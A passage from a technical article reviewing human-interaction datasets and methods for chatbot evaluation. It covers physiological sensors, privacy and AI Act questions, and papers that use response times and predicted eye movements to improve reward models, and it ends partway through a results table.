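If the markers are at 0 and 3,600 seconds in the chat log and at 3.00 and 3,603.36 seconds in the sensor file, a reaction at 1,803.18 in the sensor file belongs at 1,800.00 in the chat log. An analyst who only subtracted the initial three seconds would be off by 0.18 seconds here and by 0.36 seconds at the end of the hour. An error of this size would hardly matter for skin conductance, but it would cover most of the EEG window described above.

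Even with perfect clocks, a reaction can be matched to the wrong sentence. *GroupAffect-4* (2026), a dataset of 40 people working in groups of four, lists eye-tracker calibration drift among its known faults. When calibration drifts, the recorded gaze moves away from where the person is looking. On a page of text, it could land a line too low.

### What the existing datasets contain

The table compares six projects by what they pair and what a developer interested in workload and trust would still miss.

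| Project | People and conversations | What it pairs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, by Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 people, 8,011 conversations | Background survey, scores for answers, ratings and comments on each conversation | Workload, trust scale, sensors, outcome check |
| Talk2AI, by Carrillo and colleagues | 770 people, 3,080 conversations | Trust and personality before each chat; opinion change and other ratings after it | Workload, sensors, outcome check |
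| EmoHarbor, by Ye and colleagues | 50 people, 183 conversations | User profile and the user's own ratings on ten dimensions | Workload, trust scale, sensors, outcome check |
| *ThoughtTrace* | 1,058 people, 2,155 conversations | Reasons and reactions for single messages; survey after each task | Workload, trust scale, sensors, outcome check |
| AI-assisted coding, by Burelli and colleagues | 60 people, one task each with ChatGPT | EEG, gaze, NASA-TLX and a score for the program | Trust scale; heart and skin data at one of two sites |
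| Health texts, by Sun and colleagues | 40 people in the laboratory, no conversations | Trust ratings, gaze, heart and skin data | Conversation, workload, outcome check |

The study by Burelli and colleagues comes closest. Each student did two 20-minute programming tasks in random order, one with ChatGPT beside the code editor and one without, and filled in the NASA-TLX after each. The researchers recorded EEG and gaze in both Bari and Copenhagen, but only Bari had the wristband for heart and skin data, so the full set of signals covers at most 34 people. The study didn't measure trust, though adding a twelve-item scale would have taken a few minutes. Most of the expense is in the laboratory, so a group that already has one could fill the gap cheaply.

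A dataset can contain many conversations and still leave out the users who disliked the chatbot. Of the 2,644 people who registered for Talk2AI, the researchers kept the 770 who finished all four weeks and passed the quality checks. People whom the chatbot bored or annoyed in the first week were probably more likely to drop out, and the average trust in the fourth week describes only those who stayed. Each person also spoke to only one of the four models, so differences in how people use the rating scales can distort comparisons between the models.

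EmoHarbor avoids that problem because each person tried up to five models without knowing which was which. Fifty people with five models each could have produced 250 conversations, so about a quarter are missing from the final set. The researchers interviewed participants afterwards and excluded those who had not taken the task seriously. They had also trained everyone with sample dialogues and detailed rating guidelines. Training makes ratings more consistent, but the project set out to record how each user personally experienced the support, and the training may have made their answers more alike than their experiences were.

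### Paid raters and real users

Questionnaires from paid participants are cheap. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, or roughly £16,000 for all 1,500 people, before platform fees and staff. But a paid participant may have nothing at stake. Someone who only pretends to have a lease won't lose a month's rent over a wrong answer, so she may trust the answer more easily.

What people type seems to differ too. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to tell which of seven chat datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, against 14% for random guessing. It did best on the dataset that paid crowdworkers produced, identifying 86% of those conversations. That dataset also differs in its task instructions and in the assistant people spoke to, so payment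 may not be the cause.

Choosing similar topics would probably not remove such differences. Suh and Chang matched conversations from three pairs of the other datasets by subject, purpose, length and type of follow-up, and accuracy fell by only three to six percentage points. A workload predictor trained on paid participants might therefore do worse on ordinary users, even when both groups ask about leases.

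People who use a chat service on their own bring real problems to it but have little reason to fill in forms. ThoughtTrace gives this as the reason for recruiting participants, and adds that collecting thoughts from people who had not signed up would require invasive monitoring. A chat service could show its users an optional question, but the answers would come mostly from people who were unusually pleased, angry or patient.

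Ye and colleagues and the ThoughtTrace team both paid people to bring their own problems. This is a reasonable compromise, but being in a study still affects how people behave. ThoughtTrace conversations had a median of eight turns, while those in two large collections of ordinary chats had a median of two. The researchers count this as a strength, but some participants may have kept talking because they felt they should. They had up to ten minutes for each task, and the tutorial had told them that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their notes.

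### Laboratory or daily life, many people or many sessions

A laboratory is quiet and has good equipment and somebody to notice when a sensor comes loose, but it takes up a lot of each participant's time. In the study by Burelli and colleagues, a 90-minute visit included 40 minutes of programming, and the rest went on briefing, fitting sensors, calibration and forms. Even in a laboratory, ordinary behaviour can interfere with the recordings. *Empathetic Conversational Agents* (2025) reports that the type of agent had no significant effect on people's EEG, and suggests that noise from talking may be one reason.

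When users are at home, developers can mostly collect only ratings, response times and perhaps wristband data. These signals are weaker than those from a laboratory, but they come from people in everyday situations, such as reading a lease with the television on. A sensible plan is to find out in the laboratory whether a signal tracks workload, then test whether it still does at home.

A fixed budget also forces a choice between many people and many sessions. Suppose a developer wants the average workload score of a chatbot's users. With $n$ people doing $k$ sessions each, the standard error of the average (its typical distance from the true value) is

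$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_b^2}{n} + \frac{s_w^2}{nk}},$$

where $s_b$ is the standard deviation between people and $s_w$ the standard deviation between sessions of the same person. Extra sessions reduce only the second term. If $s_b$ is 10 points and $s_w$ is 20, then 100 people with one session each give a standard error of 2.2 points. Ten people with ten sessions each give 3.7, for the same 100 sessions.

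When a signal varies a lot from person to person, recording many sessions with each person may be more useful than recording many people. *A 1000-hour EEG–EMG–audio dataset of Japanese speech production* (2026) has 1,020 hours of recordings from three people, made over several months with three EEG systems. With about 340 hours per person, researchers can study how one person's brain signals change from day to day and from device to device, but three people are far too few to show how speakers in general differ. A developer who wants to detect the tenant's fatigue from her own pulse needs something like the Japanese dataset, while one who wants to compare two chatbots needs something more like PRISM.

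Repeated sessions also show how feelings change with use. A user's trust in a chatbot on the first day may rest on what she has read about it, but by the fourth week she has seen some of its mistakes.

### Privacy and consent

Removing the names from such a dataset doesn't make it anonymous. People's eye movements and brain activity are distinctive enough that engineers have tried using them in place of passwords, so a recording could in principle identify the same person in another dataset. Ordinary demographic details can be a bigger risk. Carrillo and colleagues replaced names with random codes and describe the data as fully anonymised, but their public file includes each participant's date of birth, gender, education, type of job and household size. There are about 19,000 possible birth dates for people aged 18 to 69, so in a file of 770 people nearly everyone's date is unique. A year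 of birth would be enough for most analyses, and ThoughtTrace gives only an age range.

The conversations themselves can identify people. The consent form for *ThoughtTrace* promises that the researchers will receive no personal information, which is hard to guarantee when people write freely about their travel, health and relationships.

Research groups have handled data release differently. *ThoughtTrace* has an open licence that permits almost any use with attribution. Its documentation rules out re-identification and manipulation, but carries less force than the licence. The Japanese speech dataset is available only on application for research. *GroupAffect-4* warns that someone could infer private facts by combining body signals with personality scores, and it forbids using the data to profile individuals. *WaveMind* (2025), which presents a model that answers questions about EEG, provides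 its processing code instead of the processed recordings, which could not be shared for privacy reasons. Controlled access looks best for raw sensor data, because people cannot change their brain activity after a leak as they would a password.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still treats coded data as personal if somebody can link them back to a person. It sets stricter conditions for special categories of data, which include health, religion, ethnic origin and political opinions. Biometric data count as a special category only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely, so gaze recorded to study reading doesn't automatically qualify. But an EEG or a heart trace may reveal an illness, and would then be health data.

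People often tell chatbots things that fall under the special categories of data, although emotion itself is not one of them. Kirk and colleagues asked participants about their religion and ethnicity and invited them to discuss their values, and EmoHarbor's participants talked about personal problems. In such projects, the chat logs may need as much legal protection as the sensor data.

Explicit consent is the usual legal basis for processing special categories of personal data, though the GDPR also separately allows processing for scientific research with safeguards. People may withdraw their consent at any time. A researcher can then delete the original file, but not the copies that others have downloaded, and removing one person's influence from a trained model is very difficult. The consent form should explain this before the tenant agrees.

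American law varies by state. Colorado and California passed protections for neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Their definitions differ in ways that affect the choice of sensor:

- **California** covers measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, but not information inferred from non-neural data. EEG clearly qualifies. Skin conductance is arguable, because peripheral nerves control the sweat glands but the sensor measures the skin.
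- **Connecticut** covers only the central nervous system, so skin conductance appears to fall outside its definition.
- **Colorado** protects neural data as a kind of biological data, which it defines as data that somebody uses or intends to use for identification.

California's law applies to larger for-profit businesses, so it would not cover most university laboratories, though it could cover a company that uses the laboratories' recordings to train a product.

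### Does the EU ban on inferring emotions cover paid raters?

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if people consent. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data. Under the Act, unlike under the GDPR, physical and behavioural characteristics can count as biometric data even if nobody uses them to identify a person. The ban therefore covers software that infers a person's mood from her face or her way of typing, but not questionnaires or software that infers mood only from the words she writes. Turning a recording of skin conductance into a label such as "anxious" is an inference about emotion,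 but making the recording is not in itself.

It is less clear whether the Act treats mental workload as an emotion. The Act's preamble gives happiness, anger and satisfaction as examples of emotions and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so detecting only that a rater is tired is probably lawful. Mental workload is in neither list. The NASA-TLX also includes frustration as one of its six items, so a model that learns to predict the total score from skin conductance is partly predicting irritation and stress.

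Paid raters probably fall under the ban if a developer runs an emotion-inferring system on them as part of their job. The guidelines interpret "workplace" broadly, to include virtual spaces and self-employed people, so a contractor who rates answers at home seems to be covered. The argument is weaker for someone who takes part in a single university study for a small payment, but if she is a student at that university, the ban on emotion inference in educational institutions may apply instead.

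The Act doesn't apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research and testing on a system before it reaches the market. The ban is unlikely to apply to the study by Burelli and colleagues, because it was academic research, conducted at two European universities, and analysed workload and engagement. The exemptions are less likely to cover a company that buys a finished emotion-recognition product and runs it on its annotators every day, because that product is already on the market even if the chat model is still in development.

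The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle how far the ban extends. Until it does, a cautious developer would ask paid raters only for ratings, and would infer emotions from sensors only in a genuine research study, with volunteers whose pay and grades don't depend on taking part.

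## Using response time to measure strength of preference

Preference labels leave out how strongly an annotator preferred the chosen answer. Several research groups have tried to estimate this strength from how long each choice took.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) explains why strength of preference is worth measuring. A system may have to choose between a safe option that is always mediocre and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. The right choice depends on how much better good is than mediocre, which a ranking alone doesn't show. Strengths also help a reward model predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If people strongly prefer answer A to answer C but only slightly prefer A to B, then B is probably better than C.

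A developer could estimate strength of preference without timing by showing the same pair to many people and counting how many agree. But in large datasets, each pair often gets only one label.

### How a preference turns into a delay

Psychologists often describe choices with the drift-diffusion model. While a person compares two answers, a running total of evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better answer at a rate $r$, the difference in reward between the two. Random noise also pushes the total up and down. The person picks the first answer if the total reaches an upper boundary, and the second if it reaches a lower one. If $r$ is large, the total reaches a boundary quickly, and nearly always the one for the better answer. If $r$ is close to zero, noise causes most of the total's movement, so the choice is slow and could go either way.

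Put the boundaries at +1 and −1. Write $Y$ for the choice, coded +1 for the first answer and −1 for the second, and $T$ for the time it takes. In the simple version of the model that these researchers use,

$$P(Y=+1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2r}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y] = \tanh(r), \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{\tanh(r)}{r}.$$

The first formula is Bradley–Terry again, with the difference in reward counted double. The formula for time follows from a short argument. At the moment of choice the total stands at exactly +1 or −1, so it equals $Y$. The total is also $r$ times $T$, plus noise that averages out to zero. Therefore

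$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = r\,\mathbb{E}[T], \qquad\text{and so}\qquad r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

The strength of a preference is the average choice divided by the average time. When $r$ is zero the average time is 1, so one unit of time is what people need, on average, for a choice between equally good answers. Here is what the model predicts if that takes 40 seconds:

| Strength $r$ | People who pick the better answer | Average time | In seconds |
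|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (the answers are equal) | 1.00 | 40 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 19 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 10 |

Raising the strength of preference from 2 to 4 hardly changes people's choices but halves their average response time. Suppose 20 people compare a pair of answers at each strength. The chance that all 20 pick the same answer is about 70% at a strength of 2 and 99% at a strength of 4, so the developer learns little about the strength from a unanimous result. The average response times for the two pairs would differ by about three standard errors, which is usually enough to tell them apart. A single response time is much less useful because individual times vary widely. At a strength of 2, they have a standard deviation of 0.32 around an average of 0.48.

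### Finding a favourite before time runs out

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use this ratio directly. In their version of a bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses two options to show a person and must name her favourite before a fixed amount of her time runs out. For each pair it has shown, the program divides her average choice by her average response time, then fits a linear formula for her tastes to these ratios. The alternative without response times fits a logistic regression to her choices.

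Their analysis quantifies how little information a choice-only learner gets from an easy question. The information is proportional to the variance of the answer, which is 1 for an even choice, 0.07 at a preference strength of 2 and about 0.001 at a strength of 4. The program could ask mostly close questions to get more from each answer, but people take longest over those, and it doesn't know in advance which ones are close. In simulations based on three human datasets, a choice-only version that favoured close questions did worse than one that didn't, and the version that used response times did better than both. On artificial problems with weak preferences, response times helped little but did no harm.

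The program learned from simulated choices and response times rather than the ones recorded in the human datasets. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant and used it to generate the simulated data, with 300 runs for each problem. Real participants may have hesitated for reasons outside the model, and the simulated data would not include those hesitations. The method also works best when people answer the same question several times, and most preference datasets don't contain repeated answers.

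### A loss that tolerates errors in the timing

Sawarni and colleagues do away with the repeated questions. They train one model to predict the difference in reward $r(X)$ for a pair of answers $X$, and use a second estimate, $t(X)$, of how long people take over such a pair on average. The obvious loss is the average of

$$\big(Y - r(X)\,t(X)\big)^2,$$

which is smallest when $r$ equals the average choice divided by $t$. Any error in the predicted time goes straight into the reward. If $t$ is 10% too long, the reward comes out 9% too small.

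Their "orthogonal" loss adds a correction based on the time $T$ that the person actually took, together with a rough first estimate of the reward difference, $\rho(X)$, which can come from the choices alone:

$$\big(Y - (T - t(X))\,\rho(X) - r(X)\,t(X)\big)^2.$$

If the predicted time is too long, the recorded times will on average fall short of it, and the middle term compensates. To see how well this works, take one kind of pair with true strength $r_0$ and true average time $t_0$. Minimising the loss gives

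$$\hat r = r_0 + (\rho - r_0)\,\frac{t - t_0}{t}.$$

With the orthogonal loss, the error in the final estimate is the error in the first guess multiplied by the relative error in the predicted time. Suppose the true strength is 2, the first guess is 2.2 and the predicted time is 10% too long. The obvious loss gives 1.82, while the orthogonal loss gives 2.02. The final error is tiny when both estimates are slightly off and zero when either is exactly right, but it can still be large when both are far off.

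Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the variance of the choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of their own estimate grows only polynomially. This is the problem of easy questions again, because large rewards make most choices one-sided.

One experiment used random neural networks as the true rewards and 2,000 simulated comparisons, and varied the distance of the boundaries from zero. With boundaries at 0.5, the mean squared error was 13.1 for choices alone, 10.3 for the obvious loss and 9.3 for the orthogonal loss. With boundaries at 2.5, the errors were 20.2, 13.2 and 10.1. The orthogonal correction mattered much less for picking the better of two options. With boundaries at 2.5, regret, the reward lost through wrong picks, was 0.376 for choices alone, 0.317 for the obvious loss and 0.309 for the orthogonal loss. At 0.5,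 the two losses that used response times were practically tied. Most of the improvement in picking therefore came from using response times, not from the correction.

They also ran a test on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images that models generated from text prompts. They used an existing scoring model, PickScore, in place of human preferences, and simulated the choices and response times with the drift-diffusion formula. The orthogonal loss again gave lower error and regret than the other two. Here and in the synthetic experiments, the simulated people followed the same formula that the loss assumes. The results are therefore good evidence that the mathematics works, but not that real annotators behave this way, and none of the experiments involved long text.

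### Ranking the times instead of measuring them

Kaufmann and colleagues assume less about response times, only that one annotator, working under similar conditions, chooses faster when the preference is stronger. They group comparisons, for instance by annotator, and rank each group from fastest to slowest. They then train the reward model to give faster comparisons larger differences in score.

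Suppose an annotator takes 12 seconds over one pair and 40 seconds over another. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, in the fast pair and the slow pair. The method adds a dummy item with a score of 0 at the bottom of the ranking, then calculates the probability of getting this order by drawing the items one at a time:

$$P = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

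If $s_1$ is 2 and $s_2$ is 0.5, the probability is 46%. If the reward model swaps these values, the probability is 14%, and training pushes the scores towards the right order. The dummy item encourages both differences to be positive, so the model still learns which answer won. With a single pair in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so developers can mix comparisons with and without response times.

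In simulations with 50 training comparisons and five groups of annotators who worked at different speeds, the method predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly when a drift-diffusion process had generated the data, compared with 76.3% for Bradley–Terry, which doesn't use response times. The advantage was larger, 80.8% against 76.9%, when the simulated times followed the strength of preference more closely. In the drift-diffusion case, treating all the annotators as one group lowered the method's accuracy to 69.9% and shuffling the times lowered it to 67.2%, so using misleading times gave less accurate predictions than using none.

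The next test used recorded times and real text. MultiPref is a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of chatbot answers, with four annotations for each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on it, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. To allow for differences in speed and reading time, they compared times only within the same annotator and the same one of eight text-length groups. They then tested the reward models on unseen MultiPref pairs and on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models. These are averages over 30 runs:

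| How they trained the reward model | MultiPref | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only, three passes through the data | 70.9% | 52.6% |
| Choices only, two passes | 74.2% | 51.1% |
| Ranked by response time | 72.4% | 47.2% |
| Ranked at random | 72.2% | 47.7% |
| Ranked by the strength that annotators stated | 73.9% | 53.2% |

The response times seem to have contributed nothing useful. Ranking by response time raised the MultiPref score by 1.5 points (first and third rows), but random rankings raised it almost as much, and stopping the choice-only training earlier raised it more. On RewardBench 2, ranking by response time lowered the score by more than five points.

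The method worked better when the researchers ranked pairs by how far the four annotators agreed instead of by response time. The RewardBench 2 score rose to 55.6%, three points above choices alone, and the method matched the choice-only score with about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement took four annotations of every pair, which offsets this saving, whereas measuring response time requires only one.

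Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotation form may explain the failure. The recorded time includes everything the crowdworkers did on the form: choosing, rating the strength of their preference, judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and writing a justification. Someone with a strong preference might well write a longer justification. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet repeated the test with a simpler form.

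### Adapting to a new person

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response time to help a reward model adapt to new users. The goal is to predict a user's next choice from a few of her past ones, without further training. They prove that a simplified version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, will mispredict some people's choices if it is given only past choices, even with unlimited examples. Adding response times removes this error.

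They say the result shows that adaptation from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible", but the proof covers only a one-layer model that has to apply the same linear formula to everybody. Ordinary logistic regression can recover linear tastes from enough choices, as a theorem quoted by Li, Zhang and colleagues shows. The advantage of using response times is that a simpler model is enough. The proof that response times solve the problem relies on averaging each comparison over many people with identical tastes, which a developer can't do for a single new user.

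In simulations, a small language model (GPT-2, with 124 million parameters) correctly predicted the choices of people with unfamiliar tastes 69.4% of the time without response times and 87.5% with them. For people with familiar tastes, accuracy fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%.

They then turned to recorded choices and times from 42 people, who had answered between 60 and 200 questions each. Every question offered two options, each containing two foods, and the participant would get one of the two foods in the chosen option at random. The researchers treated a small group of participants as new users and trained GPT-2 on the rest:

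| Past choices the model could read | New users, without times | New users, with times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

This experiment and the MultiPref test are the only ones in the four papers in which a model learned from recorded human response times instead of simulated ones, and only this one gave encouraging results. Its task is still far from judging text. The participants had rated every food beforehand, and the model received those ratings as input, so it did not have to estimate an option's value from its content. A chatbot's reward model has to make that estimate from the text of the two passages it is given.

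### Reading time and other problems with text

A recorded response time includes both the time people take to decide and the time they first need to take in the options, which researchers call the non-decision time. Researchers often treat non-decision time as a constant for images, but Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that in language tasks it may depend on the text.

When answers are long, reading can take up most of the recorded response time. Suppose someone spends five minutes reading two long answers and then 10 seconds on an easy choice. Later, she reads two short answers in 30 seconds and hesitates between them for 40 seconds. The recorded times are 310 seconds for the strong preference and 70 seconds for the weak one. A method that used these times uncorrected, treating slower responses as weaker preferences, would rank the two in the wrong order.

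Li, Zhang and colleagues assume that the non-decision time is constant and known, so that a program can subtract it from the response time. Leaving it in made little difference, as expected for their task, because the program only has to find the favourite, and a constant delay makes every preference look weaker but largely preserves their order. This result doesn't show that delays that change from one answer to the next would matter as little.

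According to Sawarni and colleagues, the orthogonal loss is also barely sensitive to errors in the non-decision time. Their argument appears to have a gap, because it treats the error as affecting only the predicted average time, $t$, when any delay that the developer fails to subtract also remains in every recorded time, $T$. If $t$ comes from those recorded times, both are too long by the same amount, and the delay cancels out of the correction $T - t$. The estimated strength is then the average choice divided by an average time that is too long. On the earlier scale, where an even choice takes 40 seconds, a leftover delay of four seconds reduces a strength of 2 to 1.66. With two screens of text, the leftover delay could be minutes.

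A more promising correction is to group comparisons by length, as Kaufmann and colleagues did, and compare response times only within each group. But length predicts reading time only roughly. A lease clause full of exceptions takes longer to read than a friendly paragraph with the same number of words, and an annotator who has already read three answers about notice periods will read the fourth faster.

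Grouping by annotator deals better with differences in caution. In the drift-diffusion model, a cautious person has boundaries further from zero and waits for more evidence. If her boundaries are twice as far from zero as a colleague's, dividing her average choice by her average time gives half the strength for the same preference. Ranking each annotator's times separately avoids mistaking caution for a weak preference. Sawarni and colleagues can also handle an unknown boundary, but they assume it is the same for everyone.

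Distraction is harder to correct. If an annotator stops to answer the phone, the recorded response time includes the call, so the annotator seems to have hesitated for longer than they did. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long response times, mainly to make their proofs work, and a cap would also limit the error from a half-hour break. But it can't distinguish three minutes of careful reading from one minute of reading and two of looking out of the window. Li, Zhang and colleagues list crowdworkers' wandering attention as a limitation and suggest using eye-tracking to filter out unreliable responses. Eye-tracking would remove much of the cost advantage that made response time attractive.

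Skimming may be the most serious problem, because it produces fast choices. If someone glances at two answers and picks at random, her choices average out to roughly zero over many pairs, so the estimated strength stays low. But if she always picks the longer one, her choices are both quick and consistent, which is the model's definition of a strong preference. A reward model trained on her data would learn to reward length heavily. None of the four papers offers a correction for this. Setting a minimum plausible reading time based on word count would catch the most obvious cases.

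A better experiment on text would be fairly cheap. Annotators would compare short answers and click once per pair to choose, without ratings or justifications, and the software would log when each answer appeared on the screen. Starting the clock with a "finished reading" button would cut off part of the decision, because people begin to form a preference while they read. The main test would compare a reward model trained on the choices and their real response times with one trained on the same choices after shuffling the times among pairs of similar length from the same annotator. If the real times did no better than the shuffled ones, developers would have little reason to collect them. If they did better, the next step would be to tune a language model with the reward model that used them and check its answers. None of the four papers has tuned a language model using response times, though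 Sawarni and colleagues outline how their loss could fit into direct preference optimization.

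## Using eye movements to improve a reward model

A response time is a single number for a whole choice, while an eye-tracker records where the tenant looks from moment to moment, so it could show which sentence of the long answer she kept going back to. Several research groups have used eye movements to try to make reward models more accurate. The best-known attempts used a model to predict eye movements from the text instead of tracking annotators' eyes. It isn't obvious how such a prediction can help a reward model that already has the text.

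### What an eye-tracker measures

A reader's eyes move across a line of text in jumps and take in words only during the pauses between jumps, which are called fixations. Researchers match each fixation to the nearest word on the screen and then calculate several measures for each word.

Suppose the tenant reaches the word "ambiguous" and looks at it for 220 milliseconds. She jumps back to "clause" for 200 milliseconds, returns to "ambiguous" for 180, and reads on. At the end of the answer she looks at "ambiguous" once more, for 150 milliseconds. The measures for that word are:

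| Measure | Definition | Value for "ambiguous" |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | Length of the first fixation on the word | 220 ms |
| Total reading time | All fixations on the word added together | 220 + 180 + 150 = 550 ms |
| Go-past time | All fixation time from first reaching the word until the eyes move past it to the right | 220 + 200 + 180 = 600 ms |
| Number of fixations | How often the eyes stop on the word | 3 |

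A fifth measure is the proportion of a group of readers who look at the word at all. Researchers usually take the first fixation as a sign of how easily someone recognises a word, and total reading time as a sign of the later effort to understand it. Neither measure shows why the tenant went back. She may have found the word important or confusing, or lost her place.

### Do people read preferred answers differently?

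Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested this directly in *OASST-ETC Dataset*. They took 360 prompts, each with two answers, from OASST1, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. They divided the prompts into eight sets of 45 and gave each set to three of their 24 readers, who could skip up to 15 prompts they didn't feel qualified to judge. For each prompt, a reader read and rated one answer, then the other, then chose between them. The answers were short, averaging 58 words, and every reader had at least a master's degree.

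People spent longer per word on the rejected answers. The difference in total reading time was statistically clear but small, at 0.20 standard deviations, and the differences in first fixation duration and number of fixations were about the same size. If these differences follow a bell curve, the rejected answer took longer to read per word in about 58% of pairs, so guessing that people preferred the answer they read faster would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

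Even this small difference may not come from preference. The preferred answers were much longer, and people may read faster or skip more words in a long text. The comparison used plain averages, with no adjustment for length. Preferred answers also contained longer words, but these take more time to read, so they would have reduced the difference. The original OASST1 annotators chose the labels "preferred" and "rejected", so some readers probably liked the "rejected" answer better.

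The readers often disagreed. According to the paper, 652 answers (326 pairs) were judged by all three readers of their set, who were unanimous on 214 (107 pairs). That is about a third of the pairs, not much more than the quarter expected if they had chosen at random. The true share may be higher, because the paper also says that each reader judged 30 prompts, which would mean that at most 480 answers were judged by all three readers. On the unanimous pairs, the difference in total reading time rose slightly, to 0.26 standard deviations.

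### Feeding predicted gaze to a reward model

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues call their method GazeReward. It works in four steps:

1. A gaze predictor receives the prompt and the answer and outputs one or more of the measures above for each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The predictor is frozen, meaning that the later training does not change it.
2. A small neural network turns the measures for each token into an embedding, a list of numbers of the same length as the lists that represent the text inside the reward model.
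3. The method combines the two sets of embeddings. One version, GazeConcat, places the gaze embeddings in front of the text embeddings, with a special marker at each end. The other, GazeAdd, adds each gaze embedding to the text embedding of the same token, number by number.
4. The reward model turns the combined input into a score, and trains on preference pairs with the usual loss.

They tried two predictors, one that outputs only total reading time and one that outputs all five measures. They trained both on public eye-movement recordings of people reading ordinary English text. The datasets had between 12 and 84 readers each, and none was made for judging chatbot answers.

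The table shows how often each reward model gave the higher score to the answer that people preferred. The second dataset, HelpSteer2, contains answers that annotators rated for helpfulness. The gaze column shows the best version tried for each model, and each figure averages three training runs.

| Data | Reward model built on | Text only | Best with gaze | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
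| OASST1 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 4.3 | 7% |
| OASST1 | Llama-3-8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 6.0 | 9% |
| OASST1 | Mistral-7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 4.7 | 7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.7% | 62.3% | 7.6 | 14% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 62.4% | 9.1 | 17% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral-7B | 54.1% | 58.7% | 4.6 | 9% |

The paper's headline claim of gains "of over 10%" refers to relative gains, which were that large only on HelpSteer2. The absolute gains range from 4 to 9 points.

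The test sets are small. OASST1 has 416 test pairs, so an accuracy near 68% has a standard error of about 2.3 points from the choice of pairs alone. The paper reports how much the results varied between training runs, but every run used the same test pairs, so that variation doesn't include this error.

A gain of 4.3 points is about 18 extra pairs out of 416. How convincing that is depends on how often the two reward models disagreed, which the paper doesn't report. If they disagreed on 100 pairs and the model with gaze was right on 59 of them, the gain would be about 1.8 times its standard error of 2.4 points, which is borderline. If they disagreed on only 50 pairs and the model with gaze was right on 34, the gain would be about 2.5 times its standard error, which is fairly convincing.

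All 30 combinations of dataset, base model, gaze measures and way of adding them beat the matching reward model without gaze. This is weaker evidence for the method than 30 independent successes would be, because every combination for a given model shared the same test pairs and the same text-only baseline. If that baseline scored low by chance, every combination compared with it would look better as a result.

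Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also tested the OASST1 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse answer. Guessing scores 50%. With the best gaze version of each model, scores rose from 46.9% to 58.4%, from 50.9% to 58.5% and, for Mistral, from 41.2% to 60.5%. Mistral's relative gain was 47%, but its score without gaze was below chance, so reversing all of its choices would have scored 58.8%, nearly as much as adding gaze.

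With almost 3,000 prompts, a score of 41.2% is too far below 50% to be due to chance. The Mistral model must have learned something from OASST1 that leads it to favor the wrong answers on RewardBench. It may have learned to prefer long answers, since the preferred answers in the *OASST-ETC Dataset* sample were much longer. Adding gaze data evidently weakened whatever tendency it had learned. This is useful, but numbers unrelated to eye movements might have had the same effect.

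### Spreading reading time over neighbouring words

GazeReward assigns each predicted reading time to a single token. But readers also pick up information from nearby words. In English, they take in about 3 or 4 letters to the left of the point they are looking at and 14 or 15 to the right. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore spreads each token's reading time over its neighbours before passing it to the reward model.

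Write $t_j$ for the predicted total reading time of token $j$. The weight that token $i$ receives from token $j$ falls with the distance between them, along a bell curve:

$$k_{j\to i} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \begin{cases}\sigma_{\text{left}} & \text{if } i<j\\ \sigma_{\text{right}} & \text{if } i\ge j.\end{cases}$$

The new value for token $i$ adds up what it receives from every token:

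$$g_i = \sum_j t_j\,\frac{k_{j\to i}}{\sum_m k_{j\to m}}.$$

The division makes the shares each token gives out add up to one, so the total reading time of the answer stays the same. The reward model learns the two widths during training, along with its other parameters.

In the most accurate setup on OASST1, the learned widths averaged 0.80 tokens to the left and 3.47 to the right. With these values, a token in the middle of a long answer keeps about 19% of its own reading time. About 9% goes to the tokens on its left and 72% to those on its right.

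The researchers trained each version six times, with a different random seed each time. The seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations between seeds:

| Data, model and method | Without spreading | With spreading | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
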